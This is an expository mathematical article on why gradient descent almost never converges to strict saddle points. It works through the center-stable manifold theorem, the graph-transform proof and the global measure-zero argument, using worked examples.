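# Why gradient descent almost never converges to saddle points: the center-stable manifold argument

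## Saddle points, gradient descent and sets of measure zero

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a function f of many variables. It starts at some point and repeatedly steps in the direction in which f falls fastest. Engineers use it to train neural networks, where the variables are the network's adjustable weights and f, the loss, measures its errors. The steps shrink to zero wherever the slope of f vanishes, which can happen at a minimum but also at a saddle point, from which f rises in some directions and falls in others. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent almost never converges to an ordinary saddle point. "Almost never" means that the starting points that lead to such a saddle have zero volume, so a random start has probability zero of leading to one.

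### Slope, curvature and critical points

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and it is longer where f is steeper. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how f curves near x. The theory assumes that these derivatives exist and are continuous, so the Hessian is symmetric and has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the curvature of f in that direction. It is positive if f curves up, like the inside of a bowl, and negative if f curves down, like the top of a dome.

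A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. On a landscape, it could be a valley floor, a summit or a mountain pass, and a ball placed there carefully enough would stay put. A strict saddle is a critical point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. A mountain pass is a natural example, since the ground rises to the left and right and falls in front and behind.

The definition also includes some local maxima, since the Hessian at a rounded summit has negative eigenvalues too. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, accept this because a minimisation method shouldn't end at a maximum either. The definition excludes some saddles, however. For example, x³ has a degenerate saddle at x = 0, where its slope and curvature are both zero, and gradient descent can converge to it from a whole interval of starting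 points.

### Why saddles were a worry

For a convex function, one whose graph is a single bowl, a critical point is always a global minimum. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and for them the textbook guarantee is only that the gradient tends to zero if f is bounded below and the steps are small enough. This guarantee does not distinguish minima from saddles, as Pilanci stresses in *Gradient descent on nonconvex smooth functions* with the example f(x) = ¼ Σ(xᵢ² − 1)². In n variables, its critical points are the 3ⁿ vectors with entries −1, 0 or 1, and only the 2ⁿ vectors without a zero entry are minima. With ten variables, that is 59,049 critical points and 1,024 minima. All the other critical points are strict saddles, since each zero entry contributes a curvature of −1.

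Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the main difficulty in training neural networks comes from saddle points and the flat regions around them, which slow gradient descent so much that an observer may mistake them for local minima. Part of their case came from random functions. At a local minimum, every eigenvalue of the Hessian has to be positive, and if each sign is roughly an independent coin toss, the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of variables. They also located critical points for a small network trained on downsampled images and found that those with higher error had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, as the random model predicts.

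Researchers had proposed two kinds of remedy. Dauphin and colleagues used second derivatives. Their method divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the absolute value of the curvature, which lengthens the steps in flat directions while still moving downhill. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, added random noise to every step and proved that the noisy method gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps, provided that every saddle is strict in a quantitative sense. But as Lee and colleagues pointed out, the computation needed for a curvature-based step grows with the square or even the cube of the number of variables, while that for a gradient step grows only linearly, and noise in every direction can slow convergence. The 2016 theorem was an attempt to explain why practitioners mostly got good results by running plain gradient descent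 from random starting points.

### Gradient descent as a map

The step size α is the positive number that multiplies the gradient in each update; in machine learning its usual name is the learning rate. With α held constant, one step of gradient descent takes the point x to

g(x) = x − α∇f(x).

The iteration map g sends each point to the next one, so a run of the algorithm from x₀ produces x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), and so on.

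A fixed point of g is a point x* with g(x*) = x*. Since α is positive, the fixed points of g are exactly the critical points of f. A fixed point is unstable if the derivative Dg(x*), the matrix that best approximates g near x*, has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1. A pencil balanced on its tip is similarly unstable, because it can stand still but any small tilt grows. For gradient descent, Dg(x) = I − α∇²f(x), where I is the identity matrix, so each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian gives an eigenvalue 1 − αλ of Dg. If λ is negative, 1 − αλ is greater than 1 for any step size α. Every strict saddle of f is therefore an unstable fixed point of g.

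The stable set of a fixed point is the set of all starting points from which the iterates converge to it, much as a lake's catchment area is all the ground from which rainwater drains into it. The stable set of a minimum normally has positive measure. The claim to be proved is that the stable set of a strict saddle has measure zero.

A set has measure zero, or is a null set, if balls of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A pencil line on a sheet of paper, idealised to have no width, is null in the plane. If the line has length 1, n discs of radius 1/n placed along it can cover it, and their total area, π/n, becomes as small as one likes as n grows. A null set can still be large in other respects. An infinitely long line, for example, is null in the plane. The later argument relies mainly on two facts. First, a union of countably many null sets (as many as one can list as first,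 second, third and so on) is null. Second, if one draws the starting point from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a box, the probability of hitting a given null set is zero.

An algorithm avoids a set of points if the starting points from which it converges to a member of the set have measure zero. It may still converge to a member of the set from some starting points. For example, gradient descent that starts exactly at a saddle point stays there.

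### The quadratic case

For a quadratic function one can compute everything by hand. Take f(x) = ½xᵀHx, where H is a symmetric matrix with some positive eigenvalues, some negative ones and none equal to zero. The gradient is Hx, so the origin is the only critical point, and it is a strict saddle. One step of gradient descent is multiplication by a matrix:

g(x) = (I − αH)x.

We can describe x by its coordinates along the eigenvectors of H. Each step multiplies the coordinate for eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ, independently of the others, so k steps multiply it by (1 − αλ)ᵏ. Let L be the largest |λ|, and let α < 1/L. If λ is positive, the factor is between 0 and 1 and the coordinate shrinks towards zero. If λ is negative, the factor is above 1 and the coordinate grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero.

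So gradient descent converges to the saddle only from starts whose coordinates along all the negative-curvature directions are zero. These starts form the span of the other eigenvectors, which is a lower-dimensional subspace and so has measure zero. With two variables, eigenvalues 1 and −1, and α = 0.1, each step multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. From the start (1, 0.001), the iterates approach the saddle at first and reach about (0.015, 0.045) after 40 steps. After 100 steps, the first coordinate is practically zero and the second is about 13.8. The run would have converged to the origin only if the second coordinate had started at exactly zero. Recht (2016), in the blog post *saddles again*, calls most textbook examples of convergence to a critical point that is not a minimum fragile in the same way.

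### A function with two minima and a saddle

The quadratic has no minimum at all, and its iterates run off to infinity. A function from Yurii Nesterov's textbook on convex optimization is closer to the situation of interest:

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

The graph is a valley along the y-direction with two hollows and a low pass between them. The gradient is (x, y³ − y), which vanishes at three points: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the entries are 1 and 2, so these are minima. At the origin they are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. The iteration map is

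g(x, y) = ((1 − α)x, (1 + α)y − αy³).

If y starts at 0, it stays at 0, while each step multiplies x by 1 − α, which shrinks x toward 0 for α below 1. Every point on the x-axis therefore belongs to the stable set of the saddle.

For the other starts, we follow Panageas and Piliouras (2016), *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, and take α = 1/12 on the box where x lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. One step multiplies y by (13 − y²)/12. This factor is positive inside the box, so y keeps its sign and never reaches zero. The factor is greater than 1 when |y| < 1 and less than 1 when |y| > 1. The iterates stay in the box and approach y = 1 or y = −1 without overshooting. The stable set of the saddle within the box is therefore exactly the x-axis, which has measure zero, and every other start leads to a minimum.

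On the whole plane, the stable set in this example is larger than the x-axis, although accounts of the example usually give only the x-axis without restricting the domain. The factor (13 − y²)/12 is zero at y = ±√13, about ±3.6, so one step moves every point on those two horizontal lines onto the x-axis, and the iterates then converge to the saddle. Other lines map onto those two, and the full stable set is a countable family of horizontal lines. It still has measure zero, but examining only a neighbourhood of the origin would miss most of it.

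### The theorem, and what the quadratic leaves out

The general statement also assumes that the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a twice differentiable f, this means that all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between −L and L everywhere. Suppose f has continuous second derivatives and an L-Lipschitz gradient, the step size is constant and smaller than 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent then has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle. If there are at most countably many saddles and all are strict, the probability of converging to any saddle at all is also zero, and whenever the iterates converge, the limit is almost surely a local minimum.

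Recht wrote at the time that some version of the result was surely known already, although the group had not found one. Musat and Boumal have since traced the idea in optimization back to a 2007 paper by Goudou and Munier, who applied it to a continuous-time method with momentum. The argument is now a routine tool. *Understanding axial attention in TSFMs through single location regression* (2026) uses it in a proof about training a model built on attention, a common component of neural networks. The proof reduces the problem to an iteration on two numbers that stay within a square, with five points where it could end. The point at the centre is a strict saddle, and the argument excludes it for almost every starting point.

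The theorem concerns only the limit, so a run may spend a very long time near a saddle before it leaves. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) recounts that researchers who train networks from small initial weights see gradient descent move from one saddle to the next, with long plateaus in the loss separated by sharp drops.

The quadratic case does not prove the general result, even though every smooth function is approximately quadratic near a critical point with a nonsingular Hessian. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) identifies two gaps in the argument from the quadratic case. The first is that the quadratic approximation holds only near the saddle, while a random start may be anywhere. The lines at y = ±√13 show that distant points can reach the saddle by routes that the approximation misses.

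The second gap is that a run may leave one saddle and converge to another, and there may be infinitely many saddles. Panageas and Piliouras give the function 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, whose critical points form the line (½, w, 1 − w), with w any real number. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2√2, 0 and −2√2 at each of them, so all are strict saddles. With a small step size, the stable set of each saddle is a line in three-dimensional space, which is a null set. But there are uncountably many such lines, and a union of uncountably many null sets can have positive volume, or even fill the space. In this example the lines make up a plane, which is null, but in general we need to prove that the union is null.

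The proof has a local and a global half. The local half uses the center-stable manifold theorem, which gives every strict saddle a neighbourhood in which the points whose iterates stay there forever all lie in one null set. These include points whose iterates converge to a different saddle in the same neighbourhood. Countably many of these neighbourhoods are enough to cover all the strict saddles, however many there are, which closes the second gap. The global half extends the argument to starting points outside these neighbourhoods. A run that converges to a strict saddle must at some step enter one of the neighbourhoods and stay there, and from then on it lies in the corresponding null set. Some number of applications of g therefore carries its starting point into a null set. When α is below 1/L, the points that g sends into a null set also form a null set, and repeating this for any number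 of steps adds only countably many null sets to the total.

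## Near a saddle: the center-stable manifold theorem

For a quadratic function, the starting points that converge to a saddle form a flat subspace. For a general smooth function, this set can curve, but near the saddle it still lies inside a manifold (a smooth curve, surface, or higher-dimensional counterpart) with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. The center-stable manifold theorem guarantees this for any smooth map near an unstable fixed point.

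### Shrinking, neutral and growing directions

Let x* be a fixed point of a map g in n dimensions. The eigenvalues of Dg(x*) with magnitude below 1 correspond to stable directions, those with magnitude exactly 1 to center directions, and those with magnitude above 1 to unstable directions. Each set of directions spans a subspace, and every displacement from x* is a unique sum of a stable, a center and an unstable part. Since Dg(x*) maps each subspace into itself, the three parts evolve independently to first order. The stable part shrinks exponentially and the unstable part grows exponentially, while the center part does neither.

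For gradient descent with a step size α below 1/L, each Hessian eigenvalue h gives Dg the eigenvalue 1 − αh. The function therefore curves up along the stable directions, curves down along the unstable ones, and has zero second derivative along the center directions.

The function f(x, y, z) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − z²/2 has one direction of each kind at its saddle, the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, and one step of gradient descent is

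g(x, y, z) = ((1 − α)x, y − αy³, (1 + α)z).

The stable and center directions together span the center-stable subspace, which in this example is the xy-plane. An unstable fixed point has at least one unstable direction, so its center-stable subspace has dimension at most n − 1.

### The theorem in two versions

Most papers on saddle avoidance cite the version in Shub (1987), in *Global Stability of Dynamical Systems*. It assumes that g is a local diffeomorphism at x*: on some neighbourhood of x*, g is one-to-one and continuously differentiable, and so is its inverse. There is then a ball B around x* and a surface W through x*, the center-stable manifold, with three properties:

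- W has the same dimension as the center-stable subspace and is tangent to it at x*.
- If g sends a point of W to a point of B, the new point is again on W.
- If all the iterates of a point, including the point itself, stay in B, then the point is on W.

W has dimension at most n − 1, so it has measure zero. By the third property, all points that stay in B forever lie in this null set.

The third property does not require convergence. A trajectory that stays in B lies on W whether it converges to x*, converges to another fixed point in B, or does not converge at all. Panageas and Piliouras were the first to use this for saddles that are not isolated. Lee and colleagues had applied the theorem in 2016 to each saddle separately and considered only the trajectories that converge to that saddle, so they needed the saddles to be countable.

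An older version of the theorem, from Hirsch, Pugh and Shub's *Invariant Manifolds* (1977), does not require an inverse. Musat and Boumal state the part needed to prove saddle avoidance. Suppose g is continuously differentiable and Dg(x*) has an eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1. Then there are an open neighbourhood B of x* and a null set W such that every trajectory that stays in B lies entirely in W.

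The two versions differ in scope only if Dg(x*) has a zero eigenvalue, because otherwise the inverse function theorem makes g a local diffeomorphism at x*. For gradient descent, a zero eigenvalue means that some curvature h equals 1/α. This cannot happen for step sizes below 1/L, so Shub's version was enough for the early papers. It can happen with larger steps. For example, if α = 1, the saddle of (x² − y²)/2 gives Dg the eigenvalues 0 and 2, and only the Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version applies. Shub's book leaves the non-invertible case as an exercise.

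These ideas are much older than their use in optimization. Musat and Boumal trace them to Henri Poincaré's 1881 work on differential equations. Hadamard (1901), in *Sur l’itération et les solutions asymptotiques des équations différentielles*, studied maps of the plane that fix the origin, without assuming that power series describe them. Oskar Perron published another treatment in 1929. The book by Hirsch and colleagues treated the theory for repeated maps comprehensively, and Shub's 1987 book follows its approach. The basic theorem, for fixed points without center directions, is now named after Hadamard and Perron. Dyatlov (2018), in *Notes on hyperbolic dynamics*, opens with Dmitri Anosov's remark that someone rediscovers the theorem every five years or so, and that he had done so himself.

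### Why the stable manifold is too small

Shub's theorem also gives a stable manifold and a center manifold, tangent to the stable and center subspaces respectively. The stable manifold alone is not enough to find all the points that converge to the saddle, because it contains only those that converge exponentially fast. The definition of the stable manifold in the lecture notes *Stable and Unstable Manifolds II* includes this rate of convergence by requiring the distance to the fixed point after k steps, divided by aᵏ, to remain bounded, where a is a fixed number below 1 and above the magnitude of every stable eigenvalue.

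Convergence along a center direction can be much slower than along a stable direction. Suppose gradient descent on the three-variable function above starts at (1, 1, 0) with α = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, x is about 10⁻⁴⁶, while y is still about 0.07. Each step adds roughly 2α to 1/y², so after k steps y has fallen like 1/√(2αk), and getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps. The iterates still converge to the saddle, so the proof has to account for this starting point, but the stable manifold is the x-axis, which does not contain (1, 1, 0).

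The center manifold does not contain (1, 1, 0) either. A center manifold contains the trajectories that stay in B forwards and backwards in time, and in this example the y-axis is one. Running the map backwards from this point makes x grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, so the trajectory eventually leaves any ball. Only the center-stable manifold, here the xy-plane, contains every starting point that converges to the saddle.

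If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue and the step size is below 1/L, there are no center directions, and the center-stable manifold is the stable manifold. But zero eigenvalues are unavoidable when the critical points form a curve. The gradient is zero all along the curve, so its derivative along the curve, which is the Hessian times the tangent vector, is also zero. The tangent is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Panageas and Piliouras note that symmetries of a problem, such as invariance under rescaling, produce such continuous families of critical points.

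Their function 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z has a line of strict saddles and illustrates the advantage of the larger manifold. At each saddle, the stable direction is (√2, 1, 1), and the center direction (0, 1, −1) runs along the line of saddles. The center-stable manifold of any one saddle is part of the plane that these two directions span, so it contains the nearby part of the stable manifold of every neighbouring saddle.

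### What being on the manifold does not imply

Every point whose iterates all stay in B lies on W, but the converse can fail. For example, the function −x⁴/4 − y²/2 has a maximum at the origin, which is a strict critical point with one center direction and one unstable direction. Gradient descent sends (x, y) to (x + αx³, (1 + α)y). The x-axis is a center-stable manifold, but every point on it except the origin moves away and eventually leaves B. W can therefore be much larger than the set of points that stay in B. The argument still holds, because every subset of a null set is null.

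Nor is W always unique. Shub points out that a fixed point has only one stable manifold near it but may have many center-stable manifolds. They are easiest to write down for gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, in which a point moves with velocity −∇f. For the function just given, the velocity is (x³, y), and for every constant C the flow carries points along the curve

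y = C e^(−1/(2x²)), with y = 0 at x = 0.

All these curves are tangent to the x-axis at the origin, and each is a center-stable manifold for the map that follows the flow for one unit of time. The origin is the only point they share and the only point whose trajectory never leaves the ball. In general, two center-stable manifolds can differ only in points whose trajectories leave the ball, so the proof can use any of them.

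### Computing a curved manifold

In these examples we could read off a center-stable manifold from the formula for the map. The map

g(x, y) = (x/2, 2y − x²)

requires a calculation. It is not a gradient descent map, since its derivative is not a symmetric matrix, but the theorem does not need symmetry. At the origin, which is a fixed point, Dg has eigenvalues 1/2 along the x-axis and 2 along the y-axis. The x-axis is therefore the center-stable subspace, but it is not the center-stable manifold. From (1, 0), for example, the iterates are (0.5, −1), (0.25, −2.25) and (0.125, −4.5625), and they continue downwards for ever. The x² term pushes them off the axis, and the doubling of y does the rest.

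To find the manifold, start with the x-axis as a guess and improve it by working backwards. Which points does g send onto the x-axis? They are the points with 2y − x² = 0, which form the parabola y = 0.5x². Then find the points that g sends onto this parabola, and so on. In general, g sends (x, y) onto the parabola with coefficient a if

2y − x² = a(x/2)², that is, y = (1/2 + a/8)x².

So one backward step replaces the coefficient a by 1/2 + a/8. Starting from a = 0, the coefficients are 0.5, 0.5625, 0.5703 and 0.5713, and they converge to 4/7 (about 0.5714), the solution of a = 1/2 + a/8. Each step divides the error by 8. The k-th parabola consists of exactly the points that land on the x-axis after k steps.

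The limiting parabola y = (4/7)x² is invariant: g sends each of its points to another of its points. For instance, (1, 4/7) goes to (1/2, 1/7). On the parabola x halves at every step, so the iterates converge to the origin. To see what happens elsewhere, let d = y − (4/7)x² be the vertical deviation from the parabola. After one step it is

(2y − x²) − (4/7)(x/2)² = 2y − (8/7)x² = 2d.

The deviation d doubles at every step, so the iterates from any point with d ≠ 0 diverge to infinity, and the parabola is exactly the stable set of the origin. The starting point (1, 0.571) agrees with the parabola to three decimal places. Its iterates come close to the origin, reaching about (0.031, −0.013) after five steps, but then move away, and y is about −0.44 after ten steps.

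Gradient descent produces curved manifolds in the same way. Take f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + x²y, whose iteration map is

g(x, y) = ((1 − α)x − 2αxy, (1 + α)y − αx²).

For an invariant curve of the form y = ax² plus smaller terms, comparing the coefficients of x² gives (1 + α)a − α = a(1 − α)², so a = 1/(3 − α). This is about 0.345 for α = 0.1 and 0.4 for α = 0.5, so the center-stable manifold depends on the step size as well as on f. For α = 1 the coefficient is 1/2, but g is not one-to-one near the origin because it sends both (x, 0) and (−x, 0) to (0, −x²). We therefore need the Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version in this case.

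### The conditions for the general proof

The general proof has the same two parts as the calculation for g(x, y) = (x/2, 2y − x²). It constructs an invariant graph by working backwards, then shows that the deviation from this graph grows. In *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, Muşat and Boumal (2026) give a short version of Hirsch and colleagues' argument and then adapt it to maps that change from step to step.

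Place the fixed point at the origin and let T = Dg(0). Write each point as (u, v), where u is its center-stable part and v its unstable part. Each subspace has its own norm, and the norm of (u, v) is the larger of ‖u‖ and ‖v‖. The pair (g, T) is pseudo-hyperbolic if there are constants μ, λ and ε, with 1 ≤ λ < μ and ε > 0, such that

- T stretches center-stable vectors by at most λ: ‖Tu‖ ≤ λ‖u‖;
- T stretches unstable vectors by at least μ: ‖Tv‖ ≥ μ‖v‖;
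- the remainder R = g − T changes by at most ε times the distance moved, and ε < (μ − λ)/4.

Pseudo-hyperbolicity requires only a gap between a slow and a fast rate of stretching, so the slow directions can include center directions. Hyperbolicity is stricter because it requires one group of directions to shrink and the other to grow.

For gradient descent with α < 1/L, we can take λ = 1 and μ = 1 + αc, where −c is the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian closest to zero. The Euclidean norm works on both subspaces because the Hessian is symmetric. (For a general map, we may have to choose the norms more carefully and take λ slightly above 1.) With α = 0.1 and c = 1, this gives μ = 1.1, so ε must be below 0.025. If c were 0.01, ε would have to be below 0.00025. Weaker negative curvature therefore requires a tighter bound on the remainder, and the theorem may hold only on a very small ball.

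A smooth map usually satisfies the condition on the remainder only near the fixed point. The derivative of R is zero at the origin and continuous, so on a small enough ball, of radius r say, R changes by at most ε/4 times the distance moved. The proof then replaces g by a map that equals g near the origin and T far away:

g̃(x) = Tx + q(x)R(x), where q(x) = min{1, max{0, 2 − 2‖x‖/r}}.

The function q is 1 up to distance r/2 from the origin, falls linearly to 0 at distance r and is 0 beyond that. Inside the ball, ‖R‖ is at most εr/4 and q has slope at most 2/r, so the variation of q contributes at most ε/2 to the rate of change of qR. The variation of R contributes at most ε/4. The total is at most 3ε/4, which is below ε, so g̃ satisfies the condition everywhere. A trajectory of g that stays within distance r/2 of the origin is also a trajectory of g̃, so it is enough to prove the theorem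 for g̃. A different cut-off function can lead to a different manifold, which is one reason the manifold is not unique.

### The graph transform

From now on, we assume that g itself satisfies the conditions everywhere. The candidates for the manifold are graphs v = φ(u), where φ(0) = 0 and φ has slope at most 1, meaning that ‖φ(u) − φ(u′)‖ ≤ ‖u − u′‖ for all u and u′. The graph transform Γ turns a candidate φ into the function Γφ, whose graph consists of the points that g maps into the graph of φ. In the worked example, Γ turned the parabola with coefficient a into the one with coefficient 1/2 + a/8.

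One first has to check that this defines a function, that is, that for each u exactly one v puts g(u, v) on the graph of φ. Let g₁ and g₂ be the center-stable and unstable parts of g, and R₂ the unstable part of R. The requirement is g₂(u, v) = φ(g₁(u, v)). Since g₂(u, v) = Tv + R₂(u, v), we can rewrite it as

v = T⁻¹[φ(g₁(u, v)) − R₂(u, v)],

where T⁻¹ inverts T on the unstable subspace only. Suppose we change v on the right-hand side by some amount δ. The linear part of g₁ does not depend on v, so g₁ changes by at most εδ, and φ then changes by at most εδ as well. R₂ also changes by at most εδ. Applying T⁻¹ divides by at least μ, so the whole right-hand side changes by at most (2ε/μ)δ, which is less than δ/2. It is therefore a contraction in v, a map that brings points closer together by a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a complete space has exactly one fixed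 point, so there is exactly one solution v = Γφ(u).

This step inverts only T restricted to the unstable subspace, where all eigenvalues have magnitude above 1. The Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version therefore needs no local inverse of g, and g may flatten some stable direction completely. Shub's main proof instead pushes graphs forward under the map, which produces the manifolds associated with the faster-growing directions. To obtain the center-stable manifold, Shub applies this result to the inverse of g, so that inverse must exist.

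A similar estimate shows that the slope of Γφ is at most (λ + 2ε)/(μ − 2ε). This is below 1 exactly when 4ε < μ − λ, which is why the definition has a factor of 4. So Γφ is again a candidate, and we can apply Γ repeatedly.

It remains to show that the repeated graphs converge. Define the distance between two candidates φ and ψ as the supremum of ‖φ(u) − ψ(u)‖/‖u‖ over all u ≠ 0. Dividing by ‖u‖ keeps the distance finite even though candidates may grow without bound far from the origin. Fix u, and let v = Γφ(u) and w = Γψ(u). Both solve the equation above, each with its own function. Subtracting the two equations gives

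μ‖v − w‖ ≤ 2ε‖v − w‖ + (λ + ε)‖u‖ · dist(φ, ψ).

The term with 2ε collects the changes in φ and R₂ that come from replacing v by w, as before. The last term is the difference between φ and ψ at the single point g₁(u, w), whose norm is at most (λ + ε)‖u‖. Rearranging, we find that

dist(Γφ, Γψ) ≤ (λ + ε)/(μ − 2ε) · dist(φ, ψ).

The factor is below 1, so Γ is a contraction on the space of candidates, which is complete. By Banach's theorem, exactly one candidate φ satisfies Γφ = φ, and applying Γ repeatedly to any candidate, including the zero function, gives a sequence that converges to φ. Since Γφ = φ, the map g sends the graph of φ into itself. With μ = 1.1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.02, each application of Γ multiplies the error by at most 1.02/1.06, or about 0.96. The worked example converges much faster because its center-stable direction shrinks by a factor of 1/2, whereas the definition only uses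 the bound λ = 1.

### Why a trajectory off the graph must leave

For a point x = (u, v), let V(x) = ‖v − φ(u)‖ be its deviation from the invariant graph, measured in the unstable directions. To see how V changes in one step, we compare x with x′ = (u, φ(u)), the point on the graph with the same center-stable part. The unstable parts of x and x′ differ by V(x). After one step, they differ by at least (μ − ε)V(x), since T stretches the difference by a factor of at least μ and the remainder reduces it by at most εV(x). The center-stable parts now differ by at most εV(x).

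The point g(x′) is on the graph. The graph has slope at most 1, so between the center-stable position of g(x′) and that of g(x) its height changes by at most εV(x). Subtracting this gives

V(g(x)) ≥ (μ − 2ε)V(x).

Since μ > λ + 4ε and λ ≥ 1, the factor μ − 2ε is greater than 1. After k steps, the deviation is at least (μ − 2ε)ᵏ times its initial value. But V is bounded on bounded sets, so if a trajectory stays in a ball forever, its initial deviation must be zero, and it lies on the graph from the start. This proves the third property in Shub's list. The proof doesn't depend on where the trajectory goes within the ball, so the conclusion holds whatever the trajectory's limit is, and even if it has none.

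In the worked example, V is |d|, which exactly doubles each step. In the numerical case with μ = 1.1 and ε = 0.02, V is guaranteed to grow by at least 6% per step. Growth at any fixed positive rate eventually carries a nonzero deviation out of the ball.

### Why the graph has measure zero

The full theorem also establishes that the graph is differentiable, which takes a further argument. Muşat and Boumal point out that saddle avoidance doesn't require differentiability, because the bound on the slope is enough to make the graph a null set.

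Let m be the dimension of the center-stable subspace and n − m the number of unstable directions. A unit cube in the center-stable subspace can be divided into Nᵐ small cubes of side 1/N. Over each small cube, φ varies by at most a constant times 1/N, so that part of the graph fits into an n-dimensional box with sides at most a constant times 1/N and volume at most a constant times 1/Nⁿ. The Nᵐ boxes together have volume at most a constant times 1/Nⁿ⁻ᵐ. Since there is at least one unstable direction, this bound tends to zero as N grows, so the part of the graph over the unit cube is null. Countably many unit cubes cover the center-stable subspace, so the whole graph is null.

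## From one neighbourhood to almost every starting point

The center-stable manifold theorem covers runs that are already near a strict saddle and stay there. A random start may be far from every saddle, so we also need to know which distant points gradient descent carries onto one of the local null sets.

### The proof

As before, f has continuous second derivatives and an L-Lipschitz gradient, and the constant step size α is below 1/L. There may be any number of strict saddles. The claim is that the starting points from which gradient descent converges to one of them form a null set.

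For any set E, the preimage g⁻¹(E) is the set of all points that g sends into E. It is defined even if g has no inverse. We write gᵐ for m applications of g, so g⁻ᵐ(E) is the set of points that land in E after m steps.

1. Every strict saddle x* is an unstable fixed point of g. The center-stable manifold theorem gives it an open neighbourhood B and a null set W such that every trajectory that stays in B for ever lies in W.
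2. We can choose a list of strict saddles x₁, x₂, … whose neighbourhoods B₁, B₂, … together contain all the strict saddles. Call the corresponding null sets W₁, W₂, ….
3. Let x₀ be a start whose iterates converge to a strict saddle x*. Some neighbourhood Bᵢ on the list contains x*. Since Bᵢ is open and the iterates converge to x*, there is a step m from which all of them are in Bᵢ.
4. The iterates from step m onwards are themselves a trajectory of g, and this trajectory never leaves Bᵢ. So gᵐ(x₀) lies in Wᵢ.
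5. It follows that x₀ lies in g⁻ᵐ(Wᵢ).
6. The preimage of a null set under g is null. Applying this m times, we find that g⁻ᵐ(Wᵢ) is null.
7. Every start that leads to a strict saddle therefore lies in one of the sets g⁻ᵐ(Wᵢ), with i = 1, 2, … and m = 0, 1, 2, …. There are countably many pairs (i, m), so the union of these sets is null.

Steps 2 and 6 still need proofs. The other steps are short. The local theorem allows the limit x* in step 3 to differ from the saddle xᵢ that Bᵢ came from. The number m depends on the start and has no upper bound, so the union has to include every m. Step 3 assumes that the run converges, and the theorem doesn't count starts whose runs have no limit. Step 4 uses the constant step size, since otherwise the later part of the run would follow different maps. Muşat and Boumal adapt the argument to step sizes that change according to a fixed schedule.

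For Nesterov's function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 with α = 1/12, the union in step 7 is the family of horizontal lines mentioned earlier. It starts with the x-axis, and going back one step adds the lines y = ±√13. Each further step back adds two more lines, first y ≈ ±4.71, then y ≈ ±4.94, and so on, accumulating at y = ±5. A run that starts at y = 5 alternates between y = 5 and y = −5, and runs that start further out diverge.

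### How a preimage can fail to be null

A continuously differentiable map from n-dimensional space to itself sends null sets to null sets. Step 6 requires the converse, that the preimage of a null set is null, which can fail even for very smooth maps. The map that sends the whole plane to the origin is an extreme example, because the origin is a null set but its preimage is the whole plane.

Gradient descent can collapse space in the same way. For f(x) = Lx²/2 and α = 1/L, every start reaches zero in one step. This collapse is harmless because zero is the minimum. But Schaeffer and McCalla (2020), in *Extending the Step-Size Restriction for Gradient Descent to Avoid Strict Saddle Points*, constructed a function for which a step size of exactly 1/L moves an entire region onto the stable set of a strict saddle. Every start in that region then leads to the saddle, even though the local theorem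 still holds there.

A map has the Luzin N⁻¹ property if the preimage of every null set is null. Musat and Boumal observe that the global half of the proof requires only this property of g, and that only the local half needs g to be continuously differentiable. The early papers derived the property from stronger conditions, which are easier to check.

### Below 1/L, the gradient map has a smooth inverse

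Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that g is a diffeomorphism of the whole space, not only near the saddles, whenever α is below 1/L. This means g is one-to-one and onto, and both g and its inverse are continuously differentiable.

To see that g is one-to-one, suppose g(x) = g(y). Then x − y = α(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), and the Lipschitz condition gives

‖x − y‖ ≤ αL‖x − y‖.

Since αL is less than 1, this is possible only if x = y. A similar calculation shows how far apart two different points remain after a step:

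‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − α‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − αL)‖x − y‖.

Undoing a step therefore stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − αL). For α = 0.9/L, the factor is 10.

To see that g is onto, take any point y. We need a point x with x − α∇f(x) = y. Consider the function

P(x) = ½‖x − y‖² − αf(x).

The Hessian of P is I − α∇²f(x), whose eigenvalues are all at least 1 − αL. This bound is positive, so P is strongly convex and has exactly one minimum. At the minimum the gradient of P is zero, which means x − y − α∇f(x) = 0, or g(x) = y.

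Minimising P is one step of the proximal point algorithm on −f, which moves from y to the point x that minimises −f(x) + ‖x − y‖²/(2α). Rearranging the equation for x gives x = y + α∇f(x), an uphill step on f that uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For a quadratic function, this step divides each coordinate by 1 − αλ, which undoes the multiplication in the forward step.

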